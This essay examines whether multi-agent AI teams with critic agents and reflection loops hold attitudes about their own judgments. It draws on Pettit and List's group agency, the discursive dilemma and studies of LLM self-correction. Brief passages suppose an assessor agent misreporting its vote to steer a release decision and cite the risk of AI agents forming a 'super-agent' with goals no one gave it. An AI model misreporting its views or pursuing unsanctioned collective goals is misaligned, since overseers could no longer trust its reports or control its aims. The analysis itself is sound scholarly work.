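# Second-order attitudes and reflective self-regulation in multi-agent AI systems

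## Critics, reflection loops and the question of a system's attitudes to itself

A second-order attitude is a belief, desire or intention about one's own beliefs, desires or intentions, such as the suspicion that one has judged a colleague unfairly. People correct themselves largely through such attitudes. Many AI systems now consist of several agents, some of which check what the others produce. From outside, this resembles self-correction in a person, because part of the system evaluates a judgment the system has already reached. The system as a whole may therefore have attitudes about its own judgments, or it may only go through more steps of processing. Which is true is partly a question about how engineers build these systems and partly a question in the philosophy of mind.

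### Agents that check other agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to input. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes as the core of every AI agent. The model receives a request, calls tools such as a search engine, reads the results, updates its plan and continues until it returns an answer. A multi-agent system combines several agents, which may be copies of one model with different instructions. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, scientific research, health care and financial analysis among the fields where these systems have succeeded.

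A critic agent assesses the output of other agents in the same system. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, which is also among the most common. One agent produces a draft, and a second checks it against a set of criteria and either accepts it or returns it with feedback. The first agent then revises, and the cycle repeats until the checker accepts the draft or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds. For instance, the checker might return a draft reply to a customer that assigns a feature to the wrong pricing tier. Anthropic warns that a checker told only to judge whether a draft is good, with no further criteria, will approve whatever it receives. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* supports using a separate agent for this job because a fresh agent does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of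 the conversation that produced the work.

In a self-reflection loop, a system comments on its own output and then revises it. A single model can do this if its developers prompt it again to look for faults in its draft. A system made up of a writer and a critic can do it too, although neither comments on its own work.

A rule-checking stage compares a proposed output or action with written rules before it goes out. Either another language model or an ordinary program can do the comparison. In *Harness engineering*, the OpenAI engineer Lopopolo (2026) describes a project that used both kinds of check. AI agents wrote every line of a software product, reviewed their own changes, requested reviews from other agents and revised until all the agent reviewers approved. Linters, programs that scan code for breaches of fixed rules, enforced the product's architecture. Human review was optional,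 and agents often merged their own changes into the product. About 1,500 changes were merged this way over five months.

Such arrangements have spread quickly. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that AI agents had both written and reviewed. They found 248,641, or 8.8% of the 2.8 million agent-written pull requests they could identify. In the first quarter of 2025 there were fewer than a hundred; by the third quarter there were more than 25,000 reviewed by a different product from the one that wrote them and 57,000 reviewed by the same product. Humans may also have reviewed many of these, since the data covered only AI reviews.

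### First-order and second-order attitudes

Maria believes that the shop closes at six, wants a cigarette and intends to catch the early train. This belief, desire and intention are first-order attitudes because they are about the world. She may also suspect that her belief about the shop is based on last year's opening hours, wish that she did not want the cigarette, and intend to reconsider her travel plans at noon. These are second-order attitudes because each is about another of her attitudes.

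An attitude is second-order only if it is about the holder's own attitudes. Maria's doctor also wishes that Maria did not want the cigarette. The doctor's wish is about a desire, but it is an ordinary first-order attitude, because Maria's craving is part of the world the doctor deals with. Maria might never hear of the wish.

Uptake is the change that a second-order judgment makes in the first-order attitude it is about. Maria's doubt about her belief regarding the opening hours has uptake when it leads her to check them and drop the belief. A second-order attitude can also exist without uptake. Someone may judge that her low opinion of a neighbour has no basis and still hold it. But if none of her doubts ever changed any of her opinions, it would be hard to say what made them doubts about her opinions rather than remarks she habitually made.

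### When a group has beliefs of its own

That last point relies on functionalism, the usual starting point for asking whether anything other than a human or an animal has beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever the state is physically made of. The role consists of what tends to cause the state and what behaviour and other mental states it tends to cause. Believing that it will rain is, very roughly, being in a state that a bad forecast tends to cause and that makes one take an umbrella if one also wants to stay dry. Someone who likes getting wet may believe the forecast just as firmly and leave the umbrella at home, so no belief has a fixed behaviour attached to it, and its role always includes its relations to other mental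 states.

According to functionalism, a state counts as a pain or a belief because of its causal role, so different materials can fill that role. If stimulation of certain nerve fibres plays the role of pain in humans, a state of silicon could play it in a Martian. Similarly, an entry in a shared file could be a belief of a team of AI agents, provided that the team's evidence tends to produce such entries and the agents consult them in deciding what to do. Functionalism has many critics, especially as an account of conscious experience, but someone who doubts that any causal role is enough for a feeling can still accept that the right one is enough for a judgment.

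A group agent is a collective organised so that it has goals and judgments of its own and acts on them. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for any agent: it has states that represent how things are, it has states that encode how it would like things to be, and it can act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its representations. Firms, courts and universities can meet these conditions, but pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not. Nor do workers on strike, who act together but remain individual agents. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, makes the same distinction by asking how a group would act if things were different. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act jointly, but nothing in their organisation determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft,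 or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. Such questions usually have an answer for a company, because it has standing procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances.

List argues that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that we have provisional reason to count as real whatever a good explanation requires. *Groups as fictional agents*, a reply to List and Pettit, rejects the first claim. It argues that a close enough look at how individuals interact within a group explains what the group does, and that group agency is at best a useful fiction. The dispute affects how literally we should take talk of an AI team's attitudes. It matters much less for comparing teams, since even a fiction can describe one team's behaviour accurately but not another's.

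Extending the idea to software is a further step, because Pettit has in mind human groups, whose members knowingly play their parts. He contrasts them with ant colonies and beehives, which also pursue goals although their members follow more or less mechanical programs. It is not obvious whether a team of language-model agents is more like a human group or an insect colony. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) nevertheless applies List and Pettit's theory to fully automated corporations, which might have representations and motives distinct from those of the AI agents they consist of.

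### The question

Even if a team of AI agents counts as a group agent, it does not hold an attitude about its own judgment merely because one member assesses another's output. The critic is part of the team and the judgment is the team's, but if that were enough, a company would doubt its own accounts whenever a clerk in the post room did. The clerk's doubt is about the company's judgment and occurs inside the company, but it is still only the clerk's, much as the wish that Maria should stop craving cigarettes was only her doctor's. For the doubt to be the company's, something about the company's organisation would have to give it that standing.

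An improvement in the team's answers would not settle the matter either. Fan and colleagues propose a measure of what collaboration contributes, the ratio

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

where Φ_M is the performance of the multi-agent system and Φ_S is the best performance that a single agent can reach with the same total budget of computing. A value above 1 means that the agents gain something by working together that extra computing alone would not have bought. That is a sensible test of whether a critic is worth its cost. A team could pass it, however, simply by dividing the work well, with no component that dealt with the team's own judgments.

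Philosophers have set more exacting standards. Philip Pettit's theory of group reasoning concerns groups that form judgments about their own judgments. Harry Frankfurt called an agent a "wanton" if it has desires but does not care which of them moves it to act. Pettit and Michael Smith use "orthonomy" to mean being governed by one's own beliefs about what one ought to believe, want and do.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 multi-round debates among AI agents that ended in a wrong answer. Failures of recovery or correction occurred in 94.9% of them, but that figure is not very informative alone, since a debate that ends wrong has by definition not recovered. A comparison with 500 debates that ended right is more useful. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, whereas a wrong framing persisted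 through the discussion in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. Agents in the failed debates often kept their answer even when a correction was available to them. The agents ran on open-weight models, some of them small, so stronger systems may well do better. Still, the debates show that a system can fail to correct itself even when the discussion contains the correction it needs.

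A system's ability to assess its own views also matters to anyone who wants to reason with it. Someone who objects to a person's view expects that person to consider the objection and then either change the view or answer. If no part of a system can weigh an objection against the system's existing views, the objector can only put up with its outputs or rebuild it. This matters more if the system has aims that nobody gave it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats it as a key safety problem that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member.

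### A team that decides on a release

The team described here is an illustration, and so are its three designs. A company leaves it to a team of AI agents to decide whether to release a change to its software. An author agent writes the change and later drafts the team's verdict. Three assessor agents vote on three propositions:

- p: the tests suffice.
- q: the change is secure.
- r: the company can undo the change.

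Release requires all three. The assessors also vote on release itself, and the team keeps all its votes and verdicts in a shared record. One day the votes fall like this:

| | p (tests) | q (security) | r (undoing) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Assessor 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Assessor 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each assessor is consistent, opposing release because it doubts one of p, q and r, and each doubts a different one. Yet by majority the team accepts p, q and r, which is everything release requires, and also rejects release. Pettit gives a smaller example, with two propositions and their conjunction, and points out that a group guided by majority votes alone can get stuck with such a combination and be unresponsive to criticism of it. Suppose the author agent follows the votes on p, q and r and drafts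 a verdict in favour of release.

In design A, a critic agent reads the draft and comments that the case for security is weak. The author agent may then revise the draft or send it out unchanged, and the design favours neither choice. Comments from AI reviewers are often advisory in practice too. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite earlier research in which developers accepted only a minority of the suggestions made by CodeRabbit, a widely used reviewing tool.

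In design B, a rule-checker enforces a written policy that no release notice may go out for a change that any assessor has voted insecure. Assessor 2 has voted the change insecure, so the rule-checker blocks the notice. The company may be entirely happy with that, but the team's judgments haven't changed. The record still shows a majority for q, and if another agent consults it the next morning to see whether a second change can safely build on the first, it will find the first listed as secure and go ahead. Real rule-checkers can do more than block. In Lopopolo's project, the linters' error messages included repair instructions, which went straight to the agent that had broken the rule. Design B omits such messages to show blocking on its own.

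In design C, a reviewer agent reads the record of the team's judgments and can reopen any of them. The record gives the reviewer system-level feedback, which is information available inside the group about what the group as a whole already judges and intends. The reviewer detects that the team cannot consistently accept p, q and r and also reject release, so it reopens q. The assessors reconsider the security question, this time with Assessor 2's objection before them, and vote two to one that the change is not secure. The new judgment replaces the old one in the record, and the author agent changes the verdict. The agent that reads the record the next morning does not build on the first change.

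Working systems already have the components needed for design C. Anthropic describes teams whose agents all read from and write to one shared store. In Lopopolo's project, the agents kept logs of their decisions alongside the code, while background agents regularly searched the code for departures from the project's principles and proposed repairs. A reviewer with such powers could still reopen a sound judgment and leave the team with a worse one. Even when the second vote improves on the first, it is unclear whether the doubt about q was the team's or only the reviewer's.

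## How a group can form judgments about its own judgments

In *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007), Pettit distinguishes being rational from reasoning. A system is rational if its beliefs, goals and actions mostly fit the evidence and one another. It reasons if it also deliberately examines its beliefs to make them fit better. Simple agents are rational by design and never reason. Pettit argues that groups cannot rely on design in the same way, because the obvious methods of combining members' views can leave a group contradicting itself, so a group has to keep track of what it thinks to stay rational.

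### A robot that is rational but cannot reason

Pettit's example of a simple agent is a small robot that rolls about a table top and sets upright any cylinder it finds lying on its side. We can credit the robot with the goal of keeping the cylinders upright, and with representations of how they stand, as long as it meets three standards tolerably well. First, its attitudes should fit the evidence, so when its cameras pick up a fallen cylinder, it should register the fall. Second, its attitudes should fit each other, so it should not represent the same cylinder as both standing and lying down. Third, its actions should fit its attitudes, so given its goal, it should roll towards the fallen cylinder and lift it. If the robot failed most of the time, we would have no reason to say that it had goals or representations.

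The robot meets these standards because its engineers built it well, and it cannot improve how well it meets them. Suppose a reflection in one camera makes the robot represent a cylinder as both standing and lying on its side, so the robot rolls back and forth. An engineer can notice the conflict and fix the camera, but the robot cannot, because it represents only cylinders, not its own representations.

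A robot may take a cylinder to be lying down, but a person can also think about the proposition that it is lying down. The person can believe that this proposition is true, that a photograph supports it, or that it is inconsistent with the proposition that every cylinder is standing. Pettit calls these beliefs meta-propositional attitudes. In his view, language makes them possible because a sentence gives its speaker something to examine. Someone who comes to believe that two propositions cannot both be true can go back to the evidence and give one of them up, which Pettit calls reasoning.

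Reasoning about one's own judgments still depends on some built-in rationality. When a person notices that two of her beliefs conflict, noticing must itself tend to make her drop one. If she needed a further argument to drop one, she would need another to act on that argument, and so on without end. In a team of AI agents, the equivalent of this tendency is the mechanism that updates the team's record in response to a reviewer's finding, and an engineer can build that mechanism or leave it out.

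### Judging a claim and judging that one holds it

Pettit's definition covers two judgments that usually go together in a person. One is that a claim is false, badly supported or inconsistent with another claim. The other is that we hold the claim.

A teacher is marking a pile of unsigned essays and finds one whose argument contradicts itself. She doesn't recognise it as one she wrote twenty years ago, which a colleague has slipped into the pile. Her judgment that the essay contradicts itself is a meta-propositional attitude, and it is correct. It becomes a doubt about her own view only when she recognises the essay and realises that she still believes what it says.

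A critic agent is often in the teacher's position before she recognises the essay. In design A, the critic comments that the case for the change's security is weak. That is a judgment about a proposition and its support, and the critic could have made it about another company's draft. It need not know that the team already has a majority for q, or that another agent will rely on that majority tomorrow. Anthropic's advice to use a fresh agent for checking may be sound, but it makes such ignorance more likely, since a fresh agent may not know what the team has committed to.

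An agent can also judge what the group believes without judging whether that belief is true. For example, a record-keeping agent might correctly report that the team holds, by two votes to one, that a change is secure, while having no view of its own on the change's security.

For the team to doubt its own judgment, some part of it has to combine the fact that the team holds q with the finding that q is badly supported. A critic can detect some faults, such as a claim being false, without knowing who holds the claim. But each of the team's four judgments (p, q, r and the refusal to release) may look reasonable when a critic examines it separately. The team can detect an inconsistency among them only if some part of it considers all four together as the team's judgments.

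### The discursive dilemma

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, traces the problem to work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if his negligence caused the harm and he had a duty of care towards the victim. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. A majority then accepts each point, but a majority rejects liability. This result became known as the doctrinal paradox because legal doctrine fixes which points the court must consider.

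Pettit renamed it the discursive dilemma, on the ground that any group can face it if its members discuss connected questions. In his workplace example, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to decide by asking whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work and whether they can bear the loss. A majority says yes to each question, and yet all three employees oppose the sacrifice. The release team's votes have exactly this pattern. Release is equivalent to the conjunction "p and q and r", and the team's verdict depends on which votes it counts:

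| | p (tests) | q (security) | r (undoing) | p and q and r (release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Assessor 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Assessor 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority on all four | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Majority on p, q and r; logic settles release | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority on p, q and release; logic settles r | yes | yes | no | no |
| Only unanimous judgments count | open | open | open | no |

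If the team takes a majority vote on all four questions, every vote counts but the results contradict each other. If it votes only on p, q and r and derives the fourth answer from them, it releases a change that every assessor opposes. If it keeps p, q and the refusal to release, it must conclude that the company cannot undo the change, although two of the three assessors believe it can. A group can guarantee that it follows the majority of its members on each question or that its judgments are consistent, but not both.

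Pettit argues that a team can run into the same trouble even if it never votes on reasons and conclusions together, because the questions can arise one at a time. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Each vote may rest on different members' reasons, and the September vote can contradict the other two even if nobody thought of the three as one set.

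AI teams settle some questions by voting. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025), a survey of the field, found that teams commonly used either a popular vote or the decision of a single agent, and criticised both as too limited. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) adds ranked voting, approval voting and schemes in which agents divide points among the proposed answers. A team that uses such methods for months and keeps a record of its answers can run into the discursive dilemma, as the political party does, because those answers can contradict each other. This cannot happen when a team settles only a single yes-or-no question of fact.

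Nor does the problem depend on yes-or-no questions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, who mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one application, give the case of three experts forecasting a country's economy. Output (GDP) must equal output per worker times the number of workers. The experts' estimates are:

- €116,000 per worker, 25 million workers and €2,900 billion in total;
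- €87,000 per worker, 39 million workers and €3,393 billion in total;
- €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and €2,756 billion in total.

Every expert's figures multiply correctly. If the panel takes the median of each column, it gets €106,000 and 26 million, whose product is €2,756 billion, but the median total is €2,900 billion. Averages don't match either, since their product is €3,090 billion and the average total is about €3,016 billion.

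### Why a better voting rule is not enough

Majority voting might simply be a poor rule. List and Pettit proved that the difficulty is much more general. They consider any procedure that takes the members' judgments on a set of connected propositions and returns the group's judgments. They assume that each member is a perfect reasoner who has a view on every proposition, never contradicts herself and accepts whatever follows from what she accepts. They then ask for a procedure that gives the group the same virtues and meets three conditions:

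- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such members' views.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure meets all three. The core of the proof can be shown with a simpler release decision that requires only p and q. Suppose Assessor 1 accepts both, Assessor 2 only p, and Assessor 3 only q. Three propositions then have exactly two supporters each: p, q, and "not both p and q". By anonymity, only the number of supporters matters. By systematicity, equal numbers must lead to equal results, so the team accepts all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept "both p and q", because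 it has to take a view and has declined "not both p and q". But "both p and q" implies p, which the team has also declined. The argument doesn't assume majority voting, so changing the threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

Dietrich and List extended the result to estimates and grades, using a somewhat different set of six conditions. Their theorem covers any problem in which the answers to three or more questions can be jointly inconsistent but become consistent when any one is set aside. They regard one condition as more open to dispute than most, namely that the group's answer to a question should depend only on members' answers to that question. This would require a panel estimating output to ignore its members' views on productivity and employment. But they proved that a rule that violates this condition will sometimes reward members for misreporting their views. Whether members do so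 depends on how much they care about truthfulness and how much they know about the others' views, and an assessor agent that can read its colleagues' votes before casting its own knows a lot about those views.

Some rules do guarantee consistency. One that Dietrich and List discuss picks the consistent set of judgments with the smallest total distance from the members' own. If distance is the number of disagreements, the result for the release team is a three-way tie. Accepting exactly two of p, q and r and refusing release produces four disagreements with the assessors' votes, and every other consistent set produces more. So the rule blocks the release but doesn't identify whether the problem is with the tests, the security or the undoing. The team's record on security the next morning would depend on an arbitrary tie-break.

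List and Pettit describe four practical ways for a group to avoid contradictory judgments, each of which has a drawback. The group can talk until its members' views are aligned enough for majority voting to work. It can give one member authority over the result. It can give some propositions priority and derive the rest from them. Or it can accept only propositions with unusually strong support and leave the others open. For k questions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes rules out contradictions. The release team has four questions, so it would need more than three quarters of the votes, which for three assessors means all of them. The 66% supermajority threshold in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* would not help, because p, q and r would each pass with two votes out of three. Under unanimity, the team would refuse the release and leave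 p, q and r open, so the agent that consults the record about q would find no answer.

### A rule that works without feedback

One version of the priority strategy, the sequential priority rule, suits groups whose questions arrive over time. The group votes on a new question only if its earlier judgments leave that question open. If they already imply an answer, the group adopts that answer, whatever its members now think. List (2002) calls such a procedure a priority-to-the-past rule in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. It can never produce a contradiction, because the group never accepts a judgment that conflicts with its earlier ones.

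A short program could apply the rule for the release team. It would store each accepted judgment, check whether the stored judgments settle the next question, and ask the assessors to vote only if they do not. The assessors would need no system-level feedback, because each could answer the question it received without keeping track of the others. As with the table-top robot when it works properly, the record would be consistent because the mechanism was well designed.

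The drawback is that the verdict depends on the order of the questions, even when the assessors' opinions stay the same. If the assessors vote on p, q and r first, the program derives release, against the opinion of all three. If they begin with release, they refuse it. If they then accept p and q, the program derives that the company cannot undo the change. If they accept p and r instead, it derives that the change is insecure. Any three of the team's majority judgments are consistent with one another and rule out the fourth, so the team overrides its majority on whichever question comes last. The four questions can come in 24 orders. The team releases the change in six of them and refuses in the other eighteen, attributing the refusal to the tests, the security and the inability to undo the change in six orders each.

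List proved that a group using such a rule cannot avoid this dependence on order if it must handle every combination of views, treat its members equally and reach a view on every question. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore influence the result, and so can a member willing to misreport its views. Suppose the order is p, q, r and then release. Assessor 1 thinks the tests suffice but opposes release. If it votes against p, contrary to its own view, p fails by two votes to one and the program refuses the release, as Assessor 1 wanted.

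Earlier decisions should sometimes bind later ones. List mentions legal precedent, promises that a government would lose credibility by breaking, and decisions that would cost too much to reverse. Few of these considerations apply to whether software is secure. If a security flaw turns up after the team has accepted q, the rule has no step for reopening q, which is Pettit's main complaint. The group does well by the standard of consistency among its attitudes but badly by the standard of evidence.

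Hedden, in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, would trace the mistake to the earlier assumption that a group's beliefs ought to be a function of its members' beliefs. He thinks that a group, like a person, ought to believe what its own evidence supports. He assumes that evidence consists only of truths and that a body of evidence supports only one attitude to any proposition. Since p, q, r and the refusal to release cannot all be correct, the team's evidence cannot support all four. A team that followed its evidence would therefore be consistent without trying to be, and the impossibility theorems would not affect it. Hedden admits that the second assumption is controversial, and he deliberately leaves his account of what a group's evidence consists of incomplete.

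Hedden's proposal explains well why a verdict should not change with the order of the questions, since the order is not evidence about anything. It conflicts with Pettit's view less than it seems to, because Hedden separates what a group ought to believe from the procedures it should use to form its beliefs, and leaves the choice of procedures open. A team whose judgments have drifted from its evidence still needs a way to find out. A contradiction in its record is a good sign of drift, provided that some part of the team can detect the contradiction and go back to the evidence.

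### The straw-vote procedure

Pettit's solution is to treat votes as provisional and tell the members what they add up to. A straw vote is an unofficial vote that shows how opinion lies before anyone is bound by it. Fitted to the release team, the procedure takes ten steps:

1. The assessors vote on a question as it comes up.
2. The team compares the result with the judgments already in its record.
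3. If they are consistent, the result enters the record and the team moves on.
4. If they are not, the team identifies the judgments that clash, here p, q, r and the refusal to release.
5. It reports the clash to all the assessors.
6. The assessors discuss where the mistake is likeliest to lie and vote on which judgment to reopen.
7. They vote again on the judgment they have chosen, say q.
8. If they reverse it, the new judgment replaces the old one in the record.
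9. If they confirm it, they return to step 6 and choose another.
10. If no judgment gives way, the team isolates the clash so that no other decision depends on it, or, where that is impossible, admits that it has no settled view.

The procedure departs from the sequential priority rule at step 5, when the assessors receive system-level feedback. From then on, they discuss what the team thinks. None of them could have found the inconsistency in the team's views by examining its own opinions, because each assessor's opinions are consistent. In step 6, they judge that the team is probably wrong about q. This judgment identifies a claim both as doubtful and as one that the team holds, two elements that were separate in the critic agent.

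It also matters why the vote in step 7 changes. Assessors 1 and 3 both accepted q the first time, so at least one of them has to switch. It may switch because Assessor 2's objection has persuaded it that the software change is insecure, in which case the feedback has prompted ordinary thinking about software. Or it may still believe the change is secure but vote against q because the team needs a consistent position and giving up q seems to do the least damage. Such a vote expresses a view about the team's judgments that differs from the assessor's own view of the world. Human committee members regularly do this when they accept a position they would not have chosen so that the committee can have one.

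The procedure avoids the impossibility theorem without refuting it, because it is not a fixed rule for turning votes into a verdict. The same initial votes can lead to different results, depending on what the assessors say to each other in step 6. This lets the assessors respond to evidence, but it also exposes them to bad influences. They might reopen p merely because it comes first in the report, so that the order of the questions affects the result again. They might all defer to the most confident agent. A group can also complete all the steps and then fail to act on its conclusion, as in Pettit's case of a journal committee that cannot bring itself to follow its policy.

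### Leaving the review to an authorised subunit

A large group cannot hold a general discussion every time two of its judgments conflict. Pettit says it can authorise a subunit, which may be a single member, to keep track of the group's commitments, notice when a new judgment conflicts with them and decide how to resolve the conflict. The other members accept the subunit's decisions as the group's.

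List and Pettit had described something similar in discussing authority. A full dictator would make the group consistent by replacing everyone else's judgments with its own. They thought it more realistic to let someone decide what the group should think only when a contradiction arises, subject to appeal if enough members object. In their example, company directors have roughly this role, though shareholders can still revolt against them.

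Pettit's subunit needs a view of the group's commitments as well as the authority to settle a conflict. In the experiments of *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a representative agent received the other agents' answers to a multiple-choice question and was told to "determine a single, coherent conclusion". It had the last word, as an authorised subunit would, but it was asked for coherence only among the agents' answers to one question. It had no record of the group's conclusions on other questions, so it could not have noticed if its answer contradicted them.

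### Two marks of control

The table-top robot's design gets the credit when its representations are consistent, but a person who tracks down a contradiction in her own views deserves some of the credit herself. Pettit describes this as control by the person rather than by mechanisms inside her, and he gives two conditions for it that can apply to groups. The system itself must aim to be rational, and it must pursue that aim in light of its own record of what it judges and intends. The sequential priority rule always produces consistent results but meets neither condition, because it was the rule's designer who aimed at consistency, and the voting members need not know what the group has decided.

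Design A, with its advisory critic, lacks the second mark, though one could perhaps say that the team aims at well-supported verdicts, since one of its agents has that task. The critic examines a draft, not the team's judgments. Even if its comment persuades the author agent to rewrite the draft, the majority for q and the contradiction stay in the record.

Design B has neither mark. The rule-checker consults the record only to see whether any assessor has voted that the change is insecure. It never compares the team's judgments with one another. Its purpose is to block certain notices, and it could do that perfectly while the team's record became more and more contradictory.

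Design C has the second mark, because the reviewer reads the record, finds the clash and reopens one of the judgments involved. It is the design that matches Pettit's authorised subunit, except that the reviewer only chooses which judgment to reopen. The assessors decide the new verdict, as in step 7 of the straw vote.

Design C may also have the first mark, depending on details that its description leaves open. Suppose the assessors reconsider q and confirm it. If the reviewer then stops, it has carried out a routine. If it instead turns to p or r, asks for a trial run of the undo procedure, or marks the verdict as unsettled, it is behaving as though a consistent record were a goal. Similarly, we credit the robot with the goal of keeping cylinders upright because it goes to each fallen cylinder wherever it lies. If an engineer replaced the reviewer with a script that resolves every clash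 by overturning the latest judgment, the team would be back to the sequential priority rule, although a diagram of its components might look the same.

Pettit distinguishes systems that organise themselves from systems that govern themselves. In a self-organising system, the whole behaves sensibly because its parts respond to their own surroundings, and no part needs to know what the whole is doing. Beehives work this way, and so does a group that follows the sequential priority rule. In a self-governing system, parts receive information about the whole's attitudes and use it to correct those attitudes. Critics of Pettit deny that even self-governance amounts to reasoning by the group rather than by its members.

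Whether a team governs itself is separate from the familiar engineering question of whether it is centralised. Fan and colleagues divide teams of language-model agents into centralised ones, in which a core agent plans for everyone, decentralised ones, in which the group's behaviour emerges from exchanges among equals, and hybrids of the two. A central planner can assign tasks without ever checking whether the team's conclusions agree, while a team of equals can govern itself if its members share a record and follow the straw-vote procedure, which does not require a leader.

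## What critic agents and self-reflection loops achieve in practice

Pettit's straw-vote procedure lets a team reopen a judgment, but this helps only if the new judgment is right more often than the old one. When the release team votes again on q, it may correct a mistake or overturn a sound verdict. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often each happens, mostly by giving language models questions with known answers and comparing accuracy before and after review. The results depend on whether the reviewer is the model that gave the answer, a different model, or a program that runs a test.

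### Reflexion, Self-Refine and an early disappointment

Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, was one of two 2023 methods that made self-reflection loops popular. An agent attempts a task and receives a signal of whether it succeeded, such as the result of running its code. If it failed, a language model writes a short comment on what went wrong, and the agent tries again with that comment in its memory. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) counts Reflexion among the methods that showed the value of retrying with additional information, which in Reflexion includes the signal of failure.

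Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, needs no such signal. One model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it in light of the comment, repeating the cycle until it finds nothing more to fix or reaches a limit. *SAFE* (2026) notes that the method was attractive because it could improve a model's output without further training or a second model.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether such loops work when nobody tells the model that it has made a mistake. They first ran a loop that consulted the answer key and stopped as soon as the answer was right. GPT-3.5's score on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, but a loop of this kind cannot spoil a right answer, because it never reopens one. They then took the key away and asked each model to review its answer, write down any problems and answer again.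 The percentages of right answers were:

| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its mathematics answers. When it changed one, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse.

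Huang and colleagues traced earlier successes to the way researchers had set up the tests. The Reflexion experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. In a Self-Refine writing task with fixed requirements, the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the initial prompt did. With those prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the initial prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after correcting itself. They also tested a debate in which three copies of a model criticised one another over two rounds. The debate used nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% on the mathematics problems, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

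### The arithmetic of a second look

Let a be the share of first answers that are right. Suppose a check flags a share h of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, each flagged answer ends up right with probability r, and unflagged answers stay as they are. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)hr − af(1 − r)

The first term is the share of all answers in which the check catches an error and the reviser fixes it. The second is the share of all answers that start out correct but that the check flags and the reviser makes wrong.

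In a set of 1,000 answers with a = 0.7, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. A check with h = 0.6 and f = 0.2 flags 180 wrong answers and 140 right ones. If r = 0.5, half of each flagged group ends up right, so the system repairs 90 answers and spoils 70, and accuracy rises by 0.02. A worse check, with h = 0.4 and f = 0.3, flags 120 wrong answers and 210 right ones. At the same r, the system repairs 60 and spoils 105, and accuracy falls by 0.045. Both checks flag wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, but only the first raises accuracy.

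The formula assumes that r is the same whether an answer was right or wrong. This is often false because a model that has solved a problem once will probably solve it again. If flagged right answers stay right 80% of the time while flagged wrong answers still become right only 50% of the time, the second check gains 0.018 instead of losing 0.045.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses a simpler version that needs no such assumption, only the share of wrong answers that become right, c, and the share of right answers that become wrong, γ. If a is the starting accuracy, the change in accuracy is (1 − a)c − aγ, which holds exactly for any set of answers because it only counts them. Accuracy rises only if c is more than a/(1 − a) times γ. That factor is 3 when the model starts at 75% and 19 when it starts at 95%. The check that gained 2 points at 70% would therefore lose 8 points at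 95% if c and γ stayed the same.

GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 mathematics problems correctly, but only 183 after one review. Because only nine of the original answers were wrong, even a perfect review could have raised the score by just 4.5 percentage points. Reitich points out that the published totals fit anything from no repairs and eight spoiled answers to nine repairs and seventeen spoiled answers. We therefore can't tell from the totals whether GPT-4 was bad at finding its mistakes or merely too ready to change its answers.

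### Models that criticise their own answers

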